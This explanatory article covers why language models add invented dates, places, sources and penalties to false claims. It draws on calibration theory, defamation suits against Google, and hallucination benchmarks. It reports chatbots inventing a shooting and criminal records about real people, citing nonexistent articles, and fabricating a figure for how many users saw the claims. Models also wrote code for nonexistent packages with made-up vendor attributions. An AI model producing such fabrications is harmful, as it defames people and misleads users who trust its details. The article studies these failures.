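# Why language models add specific supporting detail to fabricated claims

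## What is an invented supporting detail?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes state falsehoods as fact, often with specific details that seem to confirm them. For instance, a chatbot that wrongly reports a criminal conviction may add the date of the verdict, the agency that investigated and the size of the fine.

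*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test that shows the pattern. In May 2025, the researchers asked three popular chatbots, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" They knew the answer because Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is the paper's first author. None of the chatbots searched the web.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
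| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |
| Actual dissertation | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

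All three titles are wrong, and so are all three years. ChatGPT's university is right.

The question asked only for a title, so the title is the core claim, the main statement an answer makes. The university and the year are supporting details, meaning specifics that accompany the core claim and seem to confirm it. Which is which depends on the question. If someone had asked when Kalai graduated, the year would have been the core claim. A supporting detail can also be true when the core claim is false. Kalai did study at Carnegie Mellon, so a reader who checked only the university would have found no error.

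Researchers count errors in an answer like this by breaking it into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that a checker can mark true or false on their own. The three chatbots supplied nine particulars in total, and eight were false. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this decomposition among the ways to assess long answers. Kalai and colleagues instead count a whole response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so ChatGPT's answer, with its correct university, counts the same as the other two. They accept that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for open-ended requests, such as a biography. An error rate for whole answers doesn't show whether the core claim or a detail was false.

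Later chatbots did the same. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from 11 November 2025, in which the same team asked newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three answered incorrectly. Claude gave the name of an investment fund and added that it was closed-end and traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The name is the core claim, and the type of fund and the exchange are supporting details.

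### Hallucination and confabulation

Such falsehoods are usually called hallucinations, but researchers do not agree on what the word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, all from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Many others did not distinguish a confident falsehood from an answer that openly expresses doubt.

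Some writers prefer the word "confabulation" to "hallucination". In medicine, patients confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with incorrect details, without realising the details are wrong or meaning to deceive. A medical hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Language models have no sensory experiences, so Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, consider "hallucination" misleading, though they concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and evocative. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) bases the likeness between models and patients on observable behaviour, the filling of gaps and the drive towards coherence, rather than on a shared mechanism.

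In its broad sense, a confabulation is a false statement that a model produces without knowledge of the matter and presents as fact. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that papers on language processing commonly use the word interchangeably with hallucination. Two research groups have given it narrower, conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant factors such as the random seed. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. The sotorasib error would not meet their definition,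 because some attempts produce the correct answer. One group's results about "confabulation" may therefore not apply to what the other group means by the word. The broad sense is more useful for supporting detail because it covers an invented year whether or not a second attempt would change it.

### Training, reward models and abstention

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in this text aren't labeled true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language.

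This stage produces a base model, which continues text without necessarily answering anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers typically start with demonstrations, which pair instructions with good responses, and train the model to imitate them. They then use human preferences, often through a reward model. This separate model learns from people's rankings of answers to predict, as a single number, how well people would like a new answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how the reward model scores the language model's responses, and how those scores are used to adjust the language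 model towards higher-scoring text.

The score predicts preference, which can differ from accuracy. *What Broke & Why* warns that judges of this kind can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so whatever scores well on the tests can also shape the model.

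An assistant that lacks the relevant fact can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". Models differ widely in how often they do this. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On these questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time, was right 22% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The older o4-mini abstained 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. Their shares of correct answers were almost the same, so the large difference in errors came from how often each model abstained when it didn't have the right answer.

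A model can abstain from part of an answer. It can give the core claim and leave out a doubtful detail, or state the detail less specifically. Specificity is how narrowly a statement pins down the facts, so "30 September" is more specific than "in autumn". Kalai and colleagues use this contrast to describe exam bluffs, which are often overconfident and specific. They also asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, one in January, one in June, and "03-07", which could be in March or July. The correct date is in autumn.

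### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration is a match between probabilities and frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Writers on language models apply the idea to two different matches, and confusing the two leads to mistaken arguments about invented detail.

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's actual or stated confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is hard to measure in free text because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. On questions where that share is 70%, a calibrated model should be right about 70% of the time. They tested models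 of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

Distributional calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives to kinds of text match how often those kinds occur in its training data, whether or not the text is true. If sentences about dissertations nearly always include a year, a model with good distributional calibration will nearly always include one too, even for dissertations whose year it never encountered. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) built a theory of false statements on the calibration of text generators.

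The later papers define a simple measure of it. Take the set *T* of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some cutoff. Then compare the share of the model's own output that falls in *T*, written p̂(*T*), with the share of text from the training distribution that does, written p(*T*):

δ = | p̂(*T*) − p(*T*) |

A small δ means good calibration at that cutoff, but this is a weak requirement. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model giving every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing about the language.

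A base model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its answers evenly over 365 dates. Its confidence in any one date would be 1 in 365, and it would be right about 1 time in 365, so its confidence would be very well calibrated. But each answer would be a bare date, and a reader who saw only one would see no sign of the uncertainty.

A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. If a model answers only when it is very likely to be right and otherwise says "I don't know", its confidence may closely match its accuracy. But its distributional calibration is poor if it abstains far more often than the writers of its training text did. Kalai and colleagues meant distributional calibration, and were not recommending overconfidence, when they wrote in 2026 that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated".

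Terms vary between papers. Hu and colleagues use "semantic" for the match between confidence and correctness, and "distributional" for the failure of a model's outputs to cover the range of valid responses.

### The arithmetic of added detail

Adding a detail can never make a statement more probable. For a core claim C and a detail D,

P(C and D) = P(C) × P(D given C) ≤ P(C)

because the probability of D given C cannot exceed 1.

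Suppose a model's core claim has a probability of 0.3 of being true. The model attaches three details, and each is right half the time if the core claim is true and the earlier details are right. The probability that the whole statement is true is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375

or about 1 in 27. In 70% of cases the core claim itself is false. In a further 26.25% the core claim is true but at least one detail is wrong. The bare claim would have been false seven times in ten, and the detailed version is false more than nineteen times in twenty.

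The calculation does not assume that the details are independent of one another. Once an answer has named Carnegie Mellon, adding that the university is in Pittsburgh carries hardly any extra risk of error. Adding a year is riskier, because knowing the university does little to narrow down the year. The same rule applies to making a detail more specific. Anyone born on 30 September was born in autumn (in the northern hemisphere), so the exact date cannot be more probable than the season. Someone guessing a stranger's birthday with no information has about a 1 in 365 chance of getting the date right and about a 1 in 4 chance of getting the season right.

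A system built only to avoid false statements would therefore leave out every detail that was in doubt. The three chatbots instead added doubtful details that nobody had asked for. Kalai and colleagues attribute much guessing to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Such scoring plausibly explains why a model would guess at a title, but it does not obviously explain why it would add a year and a university, which would earn nothing on a test that asked only for the title.

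Where does the detail come from when a model lacks the facts, and why do the pieces agree with each other? Does anything inside the model mark them as invented? Why do people often judge the more detailed of two statements to be more probable, even though adding detail to a statement cannot make it more probable? What in training rewards a model for adding such detail, and what reduces this behavior?

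## What do documented cases look like, and how often does it happen?

Defamation cases are a good source of examples because the plaintiffs quote the false text and set out the facts beside it. Four recent ones involve Google, three over AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results) and one over its chatbots. Most of the evidence is allegation. The two US rulings decided only that a case could proceed, and at that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's account as true.

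### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI products, mainly the models Gemma and Gemini, allegedly made about him. The judge denied Google's motion to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge took no position on whether the allegations were accurate, but noted that Google does not claim the statements about Starbuck are true.

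The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025) quotes an answer from 17 October 2025 claiming that Starbuck had once shot a man. The answer added at least ten supporting details: an exact date in February 2002, Starbuck's age, the victim's full name, a leg wound, a parking lot in Nashville, a 9mm handgun, an argument over a parking space, a police investigation, a felony charge, and a guilty plea to a lesser offence. According to the complaint, the whole story is false and Starbuck has no criminal record.

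Most of the other statements falsely reported that women had accused him of sexual misconduct, or that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Official bodies appear throughout the answers. In one, the Los Angeles police confirm an investigation, and in another, a grand jury subpoenas him. The models also cited nonexistent articles in real newspapers, sometimes under the names of real reporters. One had a headline and a publication date in November 2023. The links led to missing pages or, in one case, to a news site's general landing page.

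Some of the invented details were denials. One answer described a photograph of Starbuck in a doorway of the Capitol and added that he considered the image misleading. Starbuck alleges that no such photograph exists, that he was in Tennessee that day, and that he never commented on any such image. Such a denial makes the text resemble balanced reporting and implies that there was something to deny, even though it seems to weaken the accusation.

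A few details were true. A story about a nonexistent nanny gave the correct name of Starbuck's wife. An answer about the riot cited a real report, by the congressional committee that investigated it, but the report does not mention Starbuck.

The details changed more than the accusations did. Gemma named two accusers in response to one question and a different one in response to another. A woman called "Emily" appeared in answers from September and October 2025 with a different story each time. When a user challenged the claim of sexual abuse, Gemma withdrew it, then described the same fictional women as having complained of mistreatment at work.

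Starbuck also relies on Gemini's statement that 2,843,917 people had received false information about him. Google argued that this "admission" was unreliable. Adams accepted that it was at least possible, on the existing record, that the system tracked its users and had counted them correctly, and used the figure to infer that other people had received the 22 statements. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of what other users have seen, so the figure that helped the case proceed may well be another invented detail.

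Like Google's models, a Meta chatbot falsely linked Starbuck to the riot. He sued Meta before suing Google and later dropped the Meta case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Keene v. Google

Some of Starbuck's examples came from questions that invited an accusation, such as whether anyone had accused him of assault. The false statements about James Keene, an American author and television producer, allegedly appeared when people searched for his net worth or asked whether he was still alive.

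Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from the ruling of 14 September 2026, in which Judge Thomas Durkin allowed Keene to sue over three of four AI Overviews. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked in prison as an FBI informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The case against Hall ended in a conviction, and Keene's record was cleared.

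The overviews, which Keene dates to May and June 2025, described him as serving a life sentence without parole. One included the detail that he had murdered three women, and another that he was imprisoned in Butner, North Carolina. He had committed no murders and was not in prison. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. A life sentence for murder fits a serial killer's story better than an informant's, so the system may have merged Keene with Hall, but the ruling does not establish how the error arose. Keene alleges that Google apologised after each of his three complaints and attributed the statements to mistakes by its AI.

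Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) covers the amended complaint of 14 October 2026, which adds newer examples. In one, from 28 September 2026, Keene was sentenced to ten years in 1996, according to the overview, for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. The length of the sentence is right, but the year is before his guilty plea, and he says he was never charged with a weapons offence. Someone who knew the outline of Keene's life would recognise most of this account and might not question the rest.

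### Real details about the wrong company

In two further cases, much of the detail seems to have come from real reports about somebody else.

*Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025) is a complaint by Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, about a summary in Google's search results. The summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It added allegations of misleading promises about savings, high-pressure selling and hidden fees, and cited four real web pages. According to the complaint, none of the pages supports the claim. Two of them concerned a real lawsuit, announced on 26 April 2022, that the attorney general had brought against other solar companies. Wolf River's name does not appear on either page.

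The complaint quotes several versions of the summary. In one, Wolf River was "currently" facing the lawsuit, and in another the attorney general had sued it in 2022. A third listed Wolf River among solar lenders, although the company does not lend money, and added that the attorney general's office had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the government had never sued Wolf River, and that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after finding the claim on Google.

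The other case comes from Germany. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* describes what people saw when they searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24, or its subsidiary GeraMond, together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview said the company was known for dubious practices and listed subscription traps, poor customer service, and content that stayed locked even for paying customers. The Munich Regional Court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies. According to a summary of the ruling relayed by Moody (2026) in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, none of the linked sources contained the connections that the overview drew. The court issued a temporary injunction against Google, so its findings are preliminary.

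The table sorts the details in the four cases by type.

| | Starbuck | Keene | Wolf River | Munich publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False core claim (one example) | He shot a man | He is serving a life sentence | The attorney general sued the company | The company is known for dubious practices |
| Date | An exact day in 2002 | 1996, for his real sentence | 2022 | None reported |
| Official body | Police, courts, a grand jury | None | Minnesota Attorney General | None reported |
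| Source | Articles that do not exist | A real Wikipedia page | Four real web pages | Real linked pages |
| Penalty or outcome | Felony charge, guilty plea | Life without parole | Refunds of over $300,000 | None reported |
| True, or true of someone else | His wife's name | His drug conviction and ten-year sentence | A real lawsuit against other firms | Suspicions about other companies |
| Web search | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

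In the three search cases, the links were real but did not support the claims. In Starbuck's case, the articles did not exist. One would expect this from a model writing titles and addresses from memory, but it is not clear from his allegations whether the chatbots could search the web. Four cases are too few to show that systems with and without search generally differ in this way, but the three search cases show that access to search does not prevent a system from attaching false details to a real person or company.

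Google argued in Keene's case that users could easily check an overview against the linked page. Judge Durkin replied that many ordinary users would not do so without a reason to doubt what they had read. The judge thought a citation suggests that the overview is summarising facts from its source and that no further research is needed. This is legal reasoning about an ordinary reader and does not measure how readers behave.

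Lawsuits cannot show how often this happens, because people sue over the most damaging statements they find, and nobody knows how many accurate answers the same systems gave about them. Estimating a rate requires asking a fixed set of questions and counting both the accurate and the fabricated answers.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Invented details about a real person are hard to check because the checker has to establish what is true. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this problem by asking about things that do not exist, so any information a model gives about them is false.

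Researchers took real names from medicine, science, law, events and creative works, split them into parts, and recombined the parts into 62,411 new names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and others included a "Battle for Wagner" and a "Dock Hill miners' strike". The researchers discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. There is still a small risk that some of the names exist, but removing the 4.6% that a later web search flagged did not change the findings.

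The researchers then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it originated or where it took place. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model did not abstain. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the responses, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Six widely used open models answered questions about the full set. They went wrong on 16.2% of questions that asked directly whether something existed, and on 33.4% of those that asked what it meant. The differences between models were large. Gemma 3 12B had an overall rate of 73.3%, against 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Jung and Gonen tested other models, including four of Google's commercial Gemini models, on smaller subsets. These are some of their hallucination rates for invented events, places and works:

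| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

GPT-OSS 20B rarely confirmed that an invented event existed, but it gave a location about four times in five when the question assumed the event was real. The wording of a question can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. In the Wolf River and Munich cases, Google's autocomplete had suggested searches that already contained the word "lawsuit" or "scam".

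Newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four kinds of question in the table, and on three of the four when the researchers asked about invented technical terms. Llama 3.1 8B's low rate may come partly from a general tendency not to answer, since it was among the models that also abstained more often on common, real things.

Few people ask chatbots about a "Battle for Wagner", but the results matter more widely because the models behaved similarly with rare things that do exist. These include most private individuals, small companies and local events. Across 64 combinations of model, question and subject, the abstention rate on non-existent things had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate on rare things, but only 0.31 with the rate on common things.

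All these figures are for models without web search. Jung and Gonen observed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing. They expect it to help less with rare subjects for which a search finds some results. The Keene and Wolf River cases were close to this. The search found real pages about the right person or a related lawsuit, but the summary still got the facts wrong.

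PhantomBench counts every response except an abstention as an error. These rates are therefore not comparable with error rates on ordinary factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA, where an answer can be correct.

### Requests for software that does not exist

A programming benchmark shows more of what models add once they have accepted a false premise. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 270 requests that were impossible to fulfil and 91 similar requests that had a solution. Some of the impossible requests called for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others for a software package that nobody had published.

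The models produced ungrounded code or claims in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests, and refused or pointed out the problem in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled package name. The best model hallucinated on 23% of the requests and the worst on 90%. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was an unjustified refusal.

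The highest rate, 94%, was for packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The user's request named a fictional package, and the figure is the share of responses that went along with it. The model supplied the detail but not the package name, so the figure doesn't measure how often models make up package names.

Several of those details resemble real documentation. When asked how to use a fictional package for cleaning up web content, MiniMax-M3 attributed it to Microsoft and described its settings. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave version number 0.1.0 for a package that has no versions. When asked to rely on a property that Intel-compatible processors do not guarantee, gpt-oss 120B gave a supporting quotation that it attributed to the Intel manual. Dasu and colleagues argue that naming a vendor removes a developer's reason to check whether the package exists. Skipping that check could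 be dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

In about 66% of the hallucinations, the model responded with full confidence and gave the user no warning. In another 19%, it warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These shares are approximate because the AI judge and the human labellers agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time, though they agreed well on whether a response was a hallucination.

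The hallucination rate on impossible tasks fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For plausible packages and features that do not exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Many textbooks cover well-known impossibility results, but a model's training text contains no statement that a particular package was never published. The models hallucinated on only 14% of requests with misspelled names of real packages.

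Tone also affected the rate. Requests phrased as routine work on internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. The study tested only open-weight models that did not check a package registry, so these rates do not directly apply to commercial coding tools that can look packages up.

### What the counts leave out

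Both benchmarks label each response as a whole, so they don't count invented supporting details separately from false core claims. The answer about the shooting, with its ten or more details, would count the same as a one-word "yes" to the question of whether Starbuck had ever shot anyone.

The date and place questions on PhantomBench come closer to measuring how often models add invented supporting detail, because dates and places often serve as such detail. But these questions ask for the date or place directly, which makes it the core claim of the answer. The results therefore show how readily a model invents a date or place when asked for one, but not how often it adds one unasked.

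Jung and Gonen did a small check for unrequested detail, reading 64 responses that had counted as abstentions and therefore as successes. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related matters, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or non-existent. For example, when asked where the fictional "Delta Air train crash" had taken place, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident. It then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017, which the researchers marked as invented. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but it shows that a benchmark can count a response as a successful abstention even when it contains invented detail.

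A fuller count would identify the core claim of each answer, split the rest into atomic claims, and report the error rates for core claims and details separately. For the three chatbots that answered the question about Adam Kalai's dissertation, this would give three false core claims out of three and five false details out of six. The count would also report the error rate for details separately for answers whose core claim was true, since a reader who has confirmed the main point may be less inclined to check the rest.

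## Why does a model that lacks a fact state one precisely?

A model that learns to imitate text will state some falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this claim in a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised proof in *Nature* in April 2026. The proof covers false statements in general, so it does not explain why a model that lacks someone's birthday answers with an exact date rather than a season. That also depends on how people usually write about birthdays.

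### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof by Kalai and colleagues compares producing valid text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A language model gives every statement a probability. If it reliably produced true statements, it would have to give them higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone could use those probabilities to tell true from false. So if the training data offer no way to tell them apart, the model can't reliably produce the true ones.

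The researchers take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They count "I don't know" as valid and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then set up a test in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. To use the language model as a classifier on this test, they accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise.

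Theorem 1 relates the errors in the model's own text to the classifier's mistakes:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors.
- δ is the earlier measure of distributional calibration: the gap between the model's output and its training text in the share above a cutoff, here 1/|E|.

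The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in the model's writing. It accepts a false text only if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

The classifier can also reject true texts. Suppose the true texts it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model will also generate texts from below the cutoff about 30% of the time. If errors greatly outnumber valid texts, nearly all of that 30% must be errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model's error rate is therefore again about twice the classifier's 15%.

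Take a person whose birthday does not appear in the training text, and ignore leap years and the option of abstaining. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The theorem gives

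err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.725%

and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.726%.

If the question had asked only for the season, there would be three wrong answers instead of 364, and the same calculation would give a minimum error rate of about 67%. A random guess would be wrong 75% of the time. The theorem's minimum is therefore highest for questions with many possible answers, such as those about exact dates.

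### Facts that appear only once

Predicting a model's error rate across many people requires knowing how often it will be asked for a fact that its training text did not contain. Absent facts can't be counted directly, so Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20 of 100 birthday mentions concern people who appear nowhere else in the sample, the next mention has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

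If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The errors fall on facts that never appeared, and the share of facts that appeared once indicates how common those missing facts are. The model can memorise the facts that appeared once, so it need not get those wrong.

In full, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

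err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N accounts for chance variation in which facts the training sample included. With an sr of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. The rule of thumb is therefore accurate only for very large training sets.

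The proof treats each birthday as arbitrary, so the training text gives no information about the birthday of a person who never appears in it. The result would be the same if the true date were drawn at random after training, so no classifier can beat chance on it. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

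This analysis also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated language model would write "I don't know" as often as the writers did, but those writers lacked different facts than the model does.

Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate (sr) is close to zero and the theorem implies no minimum error rate. Indeed, models rarely get capitals wrong. Einstein's birthday also appears many times, but an ordinary person's dates may appear only in an obituary.

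Models often invent references to books and articles, and these are among the most common kinds of fabricated supporting detail. Kalai and colleagues' result on facts seen once does not explain them, because publications usually appear in many places, such as CVs, journal websites and other papers. The researchers suggest that the fault may lie in how the model stores information, since a neural network is a less reliable record of titles than a database.

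Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the theory because the models also became less well calibrated, which lowers the minimum error rate the theory predicts. Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed the paper, so the experiment was not entirely independent of them.

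### Why good calibration brings errors with it

A model can avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know", or by only repeating sentences from error-free training text. Both strategies are consistent with the theorem because they produce poor calibration. If the training text always gives the birthday and the model always abstains, δ is 1, and the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

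Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Its objective, the cross-entropy loss, is higher when a model gives low probabilities to text in the training data. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the cutoff by a factor *s*, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. They show that δ equals the steepness of the loss, as a function of *s*, at *s* = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make such adjustments should finish pretraining with a small δ.

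A well-calibrated model states birthdays about as often as the writers of its training text did, even though it often lacks the dates that those writers usually knew.

Miao and Kearns tested the role of calibration by making it worse. They repeated a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%, so that the model became overconfident about it. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

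None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished chatbot, because models can abstain, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Their example is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame benchmark scoring for the guessing that remains.

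### Objections to the assumptions

Several of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Real training text contains falsehoods, most facts can be worded in several ways, and the questions people ask a chatbot are distributed differently from its training text. They argue that relaxing these assumptions should lead to more errors, so the minimum would still hold. The argument is persuasive for falsehoods in the training text, because a model can repeat them. It is less certain for the choice of questions, because users might ask mostly about well-known facts.

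Another objection is that next-word prediction causes the errors. A model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, even if it doesn't know the right one. Kalai and colleagues answer that their proof does not depend on producing text one word at a time, and that people also speak one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, though they accept that a particular architecture can cause additional errors.

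The result on facts seen once also assumes that training examples are independent draws, which web pages are not. If ten sites copy the same obituary, its subject's birthday no longer counts as a fact seen once, but the copies teach the model nothing about anyone else. Such copying makes the predicted minimum too low. The minimum can also be too high, because some facts are not arbitrary, as the result assumes they are. For example, a surname can hint at a country of birth, so a model may guess birthplaces better than chance.

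A more technical objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that one form of Kalai and Vempala's 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough. This might raise hopes that more data would eliminate hallucination, but the paper also proves a stronger result about when hallucination is unavoidable. The objection does not carry over directly to the newer theorem, where the term that depends on the number of training examples shrinks as that number grows.

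### From a wrong answer to a precise one

In the theorem about facts seen once, a model can respond to a question about a birthday only by giving an exact date or abstaining, so it cannot give a vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn." Because the proof assumes that any answer is precise, it cannot explain the precision. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out several ways to signal uncertainty, including omitting details.

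Once vague answers are possible, the kind of error a calibrated model makes depends on how people write. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives exact dates and seasons in the same proportions as its training text. With invented proportions, the results would be:

| | Text usually exact | Text usually vague |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dates in the training text | 90% | 10% |
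| Seasons in the training text | 10% | 90% |
| Model's error rate | 97% | 77% |
| Share of its errors that are exact dates | 92% | 13% |

The model is usually wrong in both cases, but its errors are mostly precise only if the training text is.

The argument about the loss also applies here, although Kalai and colleagues do not use it this way. If a model gave exact dates less often than its training text does, slightly raising the probability of all exact dates would reduce its loss. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to be as specific as its training text, whether or not it has the facts.

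Experiments on finetuning, which follows pretraining, provide evidence that a model's guesses take the form of its training answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. One copy was trained on the correct answer to every question, including those the pretrained model could not answer. The less familiar a new question was, the more often this copy gave a definite but wrong answer. A second copy was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. A third copy was trained on just as many abstentions, scattered at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on whether a question was familiar.

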